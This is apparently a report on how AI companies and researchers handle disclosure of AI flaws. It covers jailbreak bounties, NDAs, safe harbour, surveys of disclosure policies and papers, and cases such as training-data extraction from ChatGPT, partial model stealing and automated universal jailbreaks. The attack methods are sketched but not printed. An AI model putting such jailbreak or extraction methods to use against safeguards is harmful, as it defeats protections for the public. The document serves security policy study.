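Anthropic and OpenAI partly fill this gap with separate bounties for biology. Accepted applicants to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by Anthropic's latest classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers. It grades the answers against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

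OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biology questions in a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Both companies choose who may take part and require an NDA.

Anthropic has a different arrangement for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. In 2026, after a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to a dispute with the US government, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Submitters may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may send the same jailbreak to other affected providers. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

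| Programme | Flaws covered | When the reporter may publish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | After Anthropic's written confirmation; no deadline | Paid |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
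| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | After coordinating the timing with Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Conventional vulnerabilities in its products | After a fix or sufficient mitigation, on a coordinated date | Up to $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology test | NDA covers all findings | $50,000 |

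### When reporters may publish and whom they may tell

Someone who reports a conventional vulnerability to Anthropic agrees not to reveal it to the public or any third party until Anthropic gives written notice. The policy sets no deadline for that notice, so a reporter who follows it could wait indefinitely. Anthropic states that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to help bring about "timely and safe disclosure".

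OpenAI (2025) asks reporters not to share details while it works on a fix. Once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", it works out a disclosure timeline with the reporter. This allows publication after an incomplete repair, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. In its July 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report, but did not let the reporter publish if it missed that target.

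The reporter's account may be the only detailed public record of a repaired flaw. OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. A flaw in the hosted part of ChatGPT could therefore be fixed without an entry in the public CVE catalogue.

Anthropic encourages people who find a transferable flaw to report it separately to each affected company, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. But the same policy forbids them to tell third parties about the vulnerability in Anthropic's own systems. A reporter can comply by telling a competitor only how the attack affects the competitor's product. The restriction protects Anthropic very little, because the competitor's engineers could try the same attack on Claude.

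### The deadlines Anthropic sets for others

Anthropic's models also find vulnerabilities in other people's software, and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the rules for how Anthropic reports them. The policy gives the software's vendor or maintainer much less control over publication than Anthropic keeps when others report vulnerabilities to it.

| | Reports to Anthropic | Anthropic's reports to others from 1 January 2027 |
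|---|---|---|
| Normal publication date | When Anthropic gives written notice | After 30 or 45 days, depending on severity, or when a patch appears if that is sooner |
| If the recipient doesn't reply | No right to publish | Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes on schedule |
| If the parties disagree | Anthropic decides whether a vulnerability exists | Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of its severity |
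| If attackers are using the flaw | No special rule | Seven days, with a possible seven-day extension |
| Extra time for a fix | No deadline to extend | 14 days on request if the recipient is making progress |

Full technical details follow later, usually 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. Anthropic used to wait 45 days.

Neither the difficulty of repairing AI models nor the risk of rediscovery explains why Anthropic is stricter with others. Its policy for incoming reports covers conventional website and software flaws, which engineers can usually fix completely. Anthropic can also fix its hosted services centrally, while the maintainer of a widely copied library has to wait for other people to update. The risk of rediscovery, which is Anthropic's reason for shortening its deadlines, applies equally to bugs in its own systems.

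Anthropic sets a short deadline for the recipients of its reports, but it also makes that deadline easier to meet. A person normally checks each finding before Anthropic sends it, and the report includes a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends one project many reports. This help doesn't explain why people who report to Anthropic get no deadline.

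A written deadline also doesn't guarantee publication. When Anthropic announced its new schedule in November 2026, it acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, past its own limit. It gave the maintainers another 30 days.

OpenAI treats the vulnerability reports it sends and those it receives more alike. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict publication timelines for vulnerabilities it finds in others' software, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the vendor is unresponsive or has not acted with appropriate diligence. Its rules for people who report vulnerabilities to OpenAI do not give them a matching right.

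### Evaluators' policies

Independent evaluators have begun to write their own disclosure policies. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover. The non-profit evaluator Transluce designed its policy of 27 August 2026 to meet that requirement.

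Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves the final decision on when to publish to the evaluator. Transluce generally tells the affected developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally delay publication by no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could be affected, and companies that host those systems.

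Transluce's policy counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree it is undesirable, and malicious actors could soon use it to cause concrete harm. A specific and feasible technical fix must also exist. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, although these do not fit the definition neatly. Read strictly, the requirement for a fix could exclude universal jailbreaks, because a provider may be able to block a reported jailbreak without having a specific fix for the underlying weakness.

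Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, poor handling of mental health crises, and behaving differently during tests. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publication, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Reporting that a chatbot flatters its users gives criminals little help and may lead customers to choose a better product, so there is less reason for an embargo.

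The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as help with making weapons, especially when nobody can patch the model.
- It may keep back some attack examples so that it can later test whether a fix works on cases the developer has not seen.
- It may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
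- It may have to depart from its usual practice if it has signed an NDA or similar agreement to get privileged access.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for binding agreements limits the 60-day rule considerably, because some evaluations need access that only the provider can grant, and the provider can make secrecy a condition. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy within such agreements, but it can't guarantee publication.

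### The dispute over NDAs

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both have reported jailbreaks, so they have experience of the rules and a stake in them. They accept that publishing a dangerous jailbreak early could lead to serious harm. They object mainly to secrecy without an end date. Under Anthropic's NDA, participants need the company's consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has resolved, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

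Software security went through a similar dispute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented how NDAs spread through software bounties and damaged coordinated disclosure. They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what was wrong with it, especially when payment was uncertain.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check how providers grade reports. A provider that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to play down a successful universal jailbreak. A participant cannot easily show that this has happened because the grading rubric is private, and the NDA prevents them from taking the complaint public. Governments and customers cannot see how many serious jailbreaks testers find or how quickly providers respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to publish their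 rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

The NDAs do not clearly allow someone who reports a transferable flaw to warn a second provider. Anthropic, however, may share or publish the data that participants submit, with no time limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement for its members. A warning can therefore reach a competitor, but the first provider decides whether and when to pass it on.

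The companies have published only brief reasons for secrecy. Anthropic describes the NDA as a way to protect the programme's confidentiality. The NDA forbids participants to reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers, presumably because leaked questions would make a less reliable test and knowledge of the classifiers could help attackers evade them. Both risks can remain after a particular jailbreak is fixed. OpenAI says in its policy for conventional vulnerabilities that secrecy can protect users until it has a solution or sufficient mitigation. That is a good argument for an embargo, but not for secrecy afterwards.

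Providers have a stronger case for limiting disclosure than software vendors do, because jailbreaks are harder to fix completely. As in the earlier worked example, silence can do less harm than publishing a full attack that the provider can only partly block. This is a reason to keep the exact prompts secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but a much weaker reason to hide how serious a jailbreak was or how long the provider took to respond.

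Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this distinction. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected providers. The two sides may therefore agree more on what to conceal than on who decides when a general description is safe.

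Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a provider can collect dangerous jailbreaks without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think external pressure explains the difference from its biological programme, because after the government's intervention Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process. That is plausible, but the programmes also concern different harms. People can patch software that a jailbroken model attacks, whereas some biological threats have no ready defence. Participants in the biological programme accept restrictions, but Anthropic also pays them for their reports. Two programmes are too few to show how much each factor matters.

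Strict terms may also drive researchers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X instead. They quote an online commenter with relevant interests who thought an NDA was a lot to ask. They also cite a case from software, in which a researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, to show what can happen when vendors make legal threats or break commitments. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. These are reasons to worry, but they do not show how many researchers refuse to take part.

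People outside Anthropic's bounty program can report universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats through a form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) also began to accept reports of such jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums. It kept its bounty invitation-only, explaining that this let it give participants timely feedback. Reporters who intend to publish need a reply and a publication date as well as a way to send a warning.

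### Whether fear of liability discourages replies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a provider may stay silent for legal reasons. If a company records a researcher's warning about a jailbreak and a criminal later uses that jailbreak to hurt people, the victims could cite the record as evidence that the company knew of the danger and was negligent. A company worried about such a lawsuit might prefer not to acknowledge or investigate the warning. Legal scholars raised a similar concern in 2024, arguing that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting the risks of their models.

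Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that providers care about liability, citing OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism, and Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start. OpenAI's testimony shows that liability matters to at least one company, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it. SpaceXAI's failure to answer Barton-Cooper's email could equally be due to liability concerns or to a small or disorganised safety team, and he and Gleave allow for both explanations.

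The incentive to ignore reports also has limits, because the reporter still has a copy and a court might judge a company more harshly for ignoring a detailed warning than for trying to respond. A bounty with an NDA may suit a cautious company better than silence or an open channel, because the company can learn about the jailbreak while restricting who else does. That would help explain why secrecy persists even at companies that clearly want reports.

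### Terms of service and safe harbour

Testing a model for jailbreaks may itself violate the model's terms of service. Providers' usage policies prohibit attempts to obtain harmful material, but a tester cannot show that a safeguard fails without making such an attempt. The provider may then have grounds to close the tester's account or claim a breach of contract. Researchers have more to lose from this than criminals with disposable accounts, because they may lose access to a system their work depends on.

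Anthropic offers researchers safe harbour, promising not to take legal action over research and disclosure that it considers to be in good faith and within its policy. Testers must avoid harming its systems and may exploit a vulnerability only as far as they need to prove it exists. They may not keep data they collect, attack other people's accounts, or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Residents of countries under US sanctions don't qualify.

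Anthropic presumes good faith when reporters follow its rules, which include waiting for written notice before publishing. A researcher who gave Anthropic 30 days, the same period Anthropic will soon give others, and then published without permission could lose that presumption and perhaps the safe harbour. Anthropic might still choose not to sue, but the researcher could no longer rely on its promise not to.

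Safe harbour for jailbreak testers is less clear. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but its responsible disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models, and its safe harbour protects research that follows that policy. A tester could argue that the invitation implies permission, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the protection may not clearly apply. OpenAI's July 2024 rules were more explicit. They excluded jailbreaks from rewards but extended safe harbour to research on model issues that followed the policy.

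Anthropic's promise not to take legal action against researchers does not mention account suspensions, so a tester could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose access. The promise is also subject to Anthropic's legal obligations, and Anthropic keeps the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. No company can bind prosecutors or other businesses, which is a practical problem for research on AI agents because they often use outside services. OpenAI's safety bounty requires tests of agents connected to such services through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software, to comply with the services' terms.

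Participants in the private biology bounties have clearer permission to test, and so less legal risk, than independent testers, because Anthropic gives them a special version of the model and authorises them to attack it for the programme's purposes. In exchange, they give up the control over publication that independent testers keep. Transluce's policy puts some pressure on providers to offer better terms, since a company without a reasonable safe harbour may learn of a flaw only when Transluce publishes it.

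## Surveys of AI companies' policies and of attack papers

Few AI companies have disclosure rules as detailed as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Other researchers have surveyed papers on attacks against AI models and found that almost none of those on language model security mentioned telling the provider.

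### How many AI companies accept reports

Piao, Li and Woods drew their sample from product lists that Gartner, a market-research company, maintains in nine AI categories, including model providers, code assistants and data-science platforms. Using these lists excluded companies that merely advertise "AI". They counted each company once, under its most important product. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, but it may not represent small businesses that build on another company's model. A preliminary check suggested that such businesses' policies did not yet address AI flaws.

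To find each company's disclosure policy, the researchers checked bug bounty platforms, search engines, the company's website and any security.txt file, where websites can list a security contact. Of the companies, 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The researchers found no policy or contact for the remaining 96 companies (36%). They may have missed some contacts, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

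Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, compared with 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms. The difference may partly reflect risk, since outsiders can reach a public chatbot more easily than a company's internal analytics software. But when an application runs on another company's model, someone who reports a flaw may be unable to get it fixed, because the application's maker may be unable to fix it and may not reveal whose model it uses. Piao, Li and Woods recommend that application makers either forward such reports or name the AI services they depend on.

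The 18% who mentioned AI flaws amount to 48 companies. The researchers divided the relevant parts of these companies' policies into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To test the labels, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages, chosen at random. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their score of 0.816 is high, although one researcher then coded the other 322 passages alone.

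Policies that mentioned AI were more complete in other ways. Two-thirds offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI, and 65% committed the company to a response time, compared with 31%. The gap was much smaller for disclosure guidelines, which 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of the others included. Reporters who want to know when they may publish will therefore often find no answer in the policy.

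### Which flaws companies accept

The study also counted how often a policy that named a type of flaw put it in scope.

| Type of flaw | Times policies mentioned it | Times in scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failures defined by their result, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 7 | 6 | 86% |
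| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread. The 27% for jailbreaks means 3 of 11 mentions, not 27% of AI companies. At most three of the 264 companies, or about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreaks. The equivalent figures are nine companies (3%) for model extraction and ten (4%) for prompt injection. The counts are also so small that if one company changed its mind about jailbreaks, their share would rise from 27% to 36%. The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. (The paper's text also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucinations, which do not match the counts in its own table.)

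Companies were most willing to accept flaws described by the damage they cause. Almost all accept a report that an attacker can read other customers' data, whether through a conventional bug or a prompt injection. A reporter may therefore do better to lead with the damage than with the name of the technique. This rarely helps with jailbreaks, because their harm usually falls outside the company's own systems.

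More companies in the sample excluded AI flaws because they doubted that the flaws mattered to security than because they thought them impossible to fix. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, five objected that reporters could not reproduce the problem consistently, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two argued that nobody could fix the flaws directly, although large providers often give this reason for excluding jailbreaks.

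Companies that paid for AI flaws mostly paid their usual rates. Of 33 bounties with public reward information, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional vulnerability.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

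Piao, Li and Woods sorted the companies into three profiles according to how they treat reports about AI.

| Profile | Companies | What the profile includes |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 that encourage AI reports and explain what they want; 29 that add AI products or flaws to their ordinary rules; 8 that send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | 66 whose own policies do not mention AI; 49 that use a bounty platform and have not updated their policies for AI |
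| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 with no reporting channel at all; 7 that explicitly refuse reports about AI |

The "restrictive" label makes the industry look more hostile than it is. Only seven companies refused AI reports, and one described its refusal as temporary. The other 96 had no channel for reporting any vulnerability, which suggests immature security processes more than a position on AI. Reporters face the same problem in both cases, but it is probably easier to persuade a company to publish an email address than to reverse a decision.

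Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed one that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. The platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their submission forms, so a reporter can file an AI flaw with such a company but can't tell in advance whether the company will consider it.

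The profiles describe written policies as of about August 2025, and some have since changed. For example, OpenAI was one of the eight companies with a separate unpaid channel, but it later opened its paid safety bounty. The researchers had no access to private bounties or companies' own testing. Their study covers what an outsider could learn before sending a report and does not track what happened to reports afterwards.

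### Whether policies lag behind attacks

The researchers traced how the policies had changed by comparing archived versions of web pages and the change logs of bounty platforms. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Changes remained rare until 2023, when seven companies updated their rules. At least twenty did so in 2024.

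One early date looks doubtful. The study lists Asana, a project-management software company, as accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, but gives the month as both March and June. The term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022, so the archived wording may be more recent than the date attached to it.

The researchers then compared this history with about 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They also compared it with 260 papers on attacks against AI from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. They concluded that companies had generally addressed AI flaws after researchers had studied them or the public had encountered them. Model extraction is the clearest example. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no company explicitly put model extraction in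 scope until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

A late policy change doesn't prove that a company ignored the problem. It may have accepted reports of model extraction as ordinary theft of confidential information, or dealt with the problem through internal testing. The study's growth figures are weaker evidence of a delay. The years 2023 and 2024 accounted for 70% of AI mentions in policies, compared with 45% of incidents and 46% of papers. But the paper collection covers only five years, so any two of them would contain 40% of the papers if output had been constant.

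The records also differ in subject. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Policies and academic papers concentrated on technical attacks. Part of this mismatch comes from the sources. The incident database relies on press coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false statement than a security flaw that a company fixes quietly, while the security conferences favour technical work. Piao, Li and Woods want companies to track these content problems through separate channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they don't ask companies to pay for reports of bad content.

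### Papers on the security of language models

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against language models and defences against them. None stated that its authors had carried out coordinated disclosure.

The papers date from 2019 to 2024 and come from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on natural language processing (NLP). Lent and colleagues searched it for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", then checked titles for relevance, and abstracts where necessary. For each paper, they looked for a statement about disclosure in the introduction, conclusion, footnotes and any sections on ethics or limitations. If they found none, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company".

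Lent and colleagues estimate that their sample covers at least 35% of the security papers at the main NLP conferences. If the 80 papers were a random sample from a much larger literature, finding no declarations of disclosure would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. So such declarations were very rare at these conferences. But they deliberately excluded preprints, where many papers on attack methods appear, and some teams may have told a provider privately without mentioning it in their paper.

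Many of the 80 teams also had no obvious company to tell. Some proposed defences, and many attacked models they had trained themselves or older free models such as Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa. Lent and colleagues argue that teams could still have told Google and Meta, because people continued to use those models. But a private warning about BERT probably would not have protected many users, because so many copies were already in circulation. Papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either. This is stronger evidence, because those models had owners who could act.

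Lent and colleagues give several reasons why the practice had not caught on. A provider may be unable to remove the weakness without expensive retraining. A free model may have no active maintainer. NLP researchers are also under pressure to test many models at once, which makes disclosure more work because they must correspond personally with every company affected.

They advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to acknowledge the disclosure in the paper. For freely downloadable models, they suggest emailing the developers or posting a notice on the site that hosts the model. They say researchers who cannot coordinate with the provider should consider telling other affected parties and should explain their decision in the paper. Ninety days is the traditional deadline in software security, and 60 days is Transluce's usual limit. CERT/CC's deadline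 is shorter, at 45 days. Sixty days may be more time than a provider needs to add a filter to a hosted model, but too little to retrain one.

Two papers show that some researchers choose not to notify providers. *ADVERSA* (2026), which describes jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, states in its "Responsible Disclosure" section that no provider was notified because the general techniques were already public and the work had revealed no new technical vulnerability. The paper withholds the exact prompts. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated method for finding attacks, also states that providers were not notified before submission. It offers them the attacks on request, but its released code allows anyone to generate new ones.

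The argument in *ADVERSA* is reasonable against an embargo but weaker against sending a report, because the provider could still learn which of its current models failed and how often. *REPRO* offers providers that information, but they have to find the paper first.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a review of attack papers, found no standard practice among them. Some papers released code openly, some delayed its release, and some included a disclosure statement. The review calls for a more uniform norm but does not give the number of papers that took each approach.

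### Papers in computer security

Disclosure is more familiar in computer security. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers published at the field's four leading conferences in 2024 and found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities.

The other 78% did not necessarily break a norm. Most of the papers without any discussion of ethics presented theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods, and so had no vulnerability to report. Sri Ramulu and colleagues do not state how many of the 1,154 papers did have one, so the disclosure rate among those papers is unknown. The 257 disclosures would be a rate of 86% if 300 papers had found a vulnerability, and 43% if 600 had.

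The share was 28% at USENIX Security, 24% at NDSS, 20% at IEEE S&P and 16% at ACM CCS. The first three set out expectations about vulnerability disclosure in their calls for papers that year, while CCS gave authors only minimal guidance on ethics. Written expectations may have encouraged authors to disclose, or at least to mention disclosure in their papers, but the conferences may also have published different mixes of topics.

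Three researchers coded the first 30 papers together, and two kept comparing their work up to paper 460. Researchers coded the rest individually, and the lead author checked a random 10% of the total. This makes large errors in the count unlikely, but a paper's mention of disclosure is weaker evidence than a record of what the company received and when. *ADVERSA*, for instance, would turn up in a search for "responsible disclosure" even though nobody notified the providers.

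Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, whose answers suggest that disclosure is a habit in the field. Some had a section on ethics or disclosure in the template they used for every paper. Others described practical difficulties, such as finding out which software library was at fault and whom to email. All 24 had agreed to an interview about ethics, so they probably cared more about the subject than the average author.

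### Papers on AI agents that attack computers

Some researchers build AI agents that attack computer systems, usually in a laboratory. They may have a vulnerability in the attacked software to disclose, as well as any jailbreak they used to bypass the model's safeguards. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers on such agents, including preprints. Only one reported a new software vulnerability, which its authors disclosed to the vendor. Nine reported bypassing a model's safeguards, and none of these mentioned telling the model's provider.

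Happe and Cito suggest that researchers see such a bypass as a by-product of getting the experiment to work. The contrast with the software vulnerability fits that explanation but rests on a single case. Three other papers reported contacting providers about dangerous abilities observed in the models, so some of these researchers evidently knew whom to contact. The researchers who wrote the nine papers may also have considered their bypasses too well known to report, as in *ADVERSA*.

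| Survey | Papers | Years | Disclosure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 on the security of language models, from NLP conferences and journals | 2019–2024 | None |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | All 1,154 from four computer security conferences | 2024 | 257 mention it |
| Happe and Cito | 54 on AI agents that attack computers, including preprints | 2023–2026 | 1 of 1 with a new software vulnerability; 0 of 9 with a bypass of model safeguards |

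It is plausible that security researchers disclose more often than NLP researchers, since disclosure has a much longer history in computer security, but the size of the difference is unknown. The figures of 22% for security and zero for NLP are not directly comparable because the surveys cover different years and kinds of paper, and only Happe and Cito separate the papers that had something to disclose from those that did not. The security conferences also published a great deal of theory, which lowers their percentage, whereas the NLP papers all concerned attacks or defences. However, many NLP researchers attacked models that no company maintained.

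Newer papers will be harder to compare with these. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. In the first submission round, the conference rejected more than 20% of papers, mainly because the section was missing. Happe and Cito found that, for 2026, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS asked authors who find vulnerabilities to coordinate disclosure, while the smaller EuroS&P and AsiaCCS did not. A rise in disclosure statements after 2024 may therefore reflect the new rules as well as any change in what researchers do. Several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees warned that too much regulation could lead authors to have a language model write the ethics section.

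*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that authors describe the steps they have taken to disclose a vulnerability and give a timeline for any that remain. It also recommends that authors who decide against disclosure explain why and describe what else they are doing to reduce harm. A requirement this specific would make future surveys easier to interpret, because readers could tell which teams notified the provider and which chose not to, and could judge the reasons.

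## What happened when researchers reported attacks

Surveys of papers can show how many teams told a provider about a flaw, but not what the provider did next. A few researchers have published the dates of their reports and the replies they received. In these accounts, providers usually acted on information leaks that engineers could reduce with a specific change, while people reporting jailbreaks often had trouble getting an answer. The accounts come almost entirely from the researchers, and the companies might describe the same events differently.

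### Reports to one provider

On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT drop its usual conversational style and reproduce text it had memorised in training. They recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200 and estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many. They reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November.

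The 50 days before the report made up more than a third of the time between discovery and publication. The researchers probably spent some of that time working out what they had found, since they did not realise at first that the model was repeating its training data. To prove it, they searched for the same passages in nine terabytes of public web text. Disclosure deadlines start when the company receives the report, so they don't cover this period, but anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it during that time.

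In early August, about a month after the original discovery, several independent researchers found the same method, and at least one described it on Twitter. They did not recognise the output as training data. The method was therefore partly public by the time OpenAI received the report, and the embargo mainly kept secret what the output was. One case can't establish a rate of rediscovery, but a month is far shorter than the older estimate for software would suggest.

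Nasr and colleagues also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied, including Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's downloadable model. The ChatGPT attack failed on every other commercial model they tried, so only OpenAI had to change a live product. When the 90 days ended, the researchers judged the finding safe to share and argued that it would warn developers not to use language models for private data without extreme safeguards. They borrowed the 90-day embargo from software security, so the publication date did not depend on whether OpenAI's fix would hold.

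Some of the same researchers later reconstructed the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using the probabilities returned by the company's API (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the weights, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI's cooperation let them confirm that the attack had worked, because only the company knew the true weights.

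The team also told other providers it knew to be vulnerable about the attack, along with some whose models resisted it but might be vulnerable to a variant. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The team then published in March 2024.

At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues left out one result, the size of an internal layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three days later, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the size at about 4,096. The second team had been working independently on a similar method. Carlini and colleagues lost little by leaving out the number, but the omission protected OpenAI for only a few days, since anyone with the method could measure it.

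Barton-Cooper had less success with xAI (now SpaceXAI). In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. His email included screenshots of harmful answers, with the chemical-weapon evidence redacted. Redacting it was a sensible precaution when writing to a general safety address, but it made a reply more important because the company might need to ask for the redacted material.

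Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the case public on 3 August 2026, nine to ten months after the email. They named the company and the kind of harm but left out the method. xAI may have investigated or blocked the jailbreak without replying.

One of the two had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Sending a separate email about each would be impractical, and a provider that blocked them one by one would soon fall behind. A report on the whole family of jailbreaks would be more useful, but someone at the provider would have to read it and ask questions.

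Personal contacts help to some extent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, and most outsiders don't have such contacts. Even FAR.AI, which works with several developers, has had uneven results. The developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own schedule for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

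### Reports to several providers

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) presented an automated method that generated jailbreaks on freely downloadable models. Many also worked on commercial models. The success rate reached 84% on OpenAI's models and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attacks before publishing. They expected this to stop the examples in their paper from working, but doubted that anyone knew how to remove the underlying weakness. They still released their code, arguing that the techniques were simple, similar to earlier work, and within reach of any determined team.

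This argument leaves out the less capable attackers whom Shevlane and Dafoe worried about. But researchers have since used the method widely to test defences, which would have been harder without the code. An embargo of a few months would not have resolved this disagreement, because the companies had no complete fix to prepare.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models to see whether someone watching encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or a government, could pick out questions about money laundering. Providers could at least reduce the leakage through this side channel.

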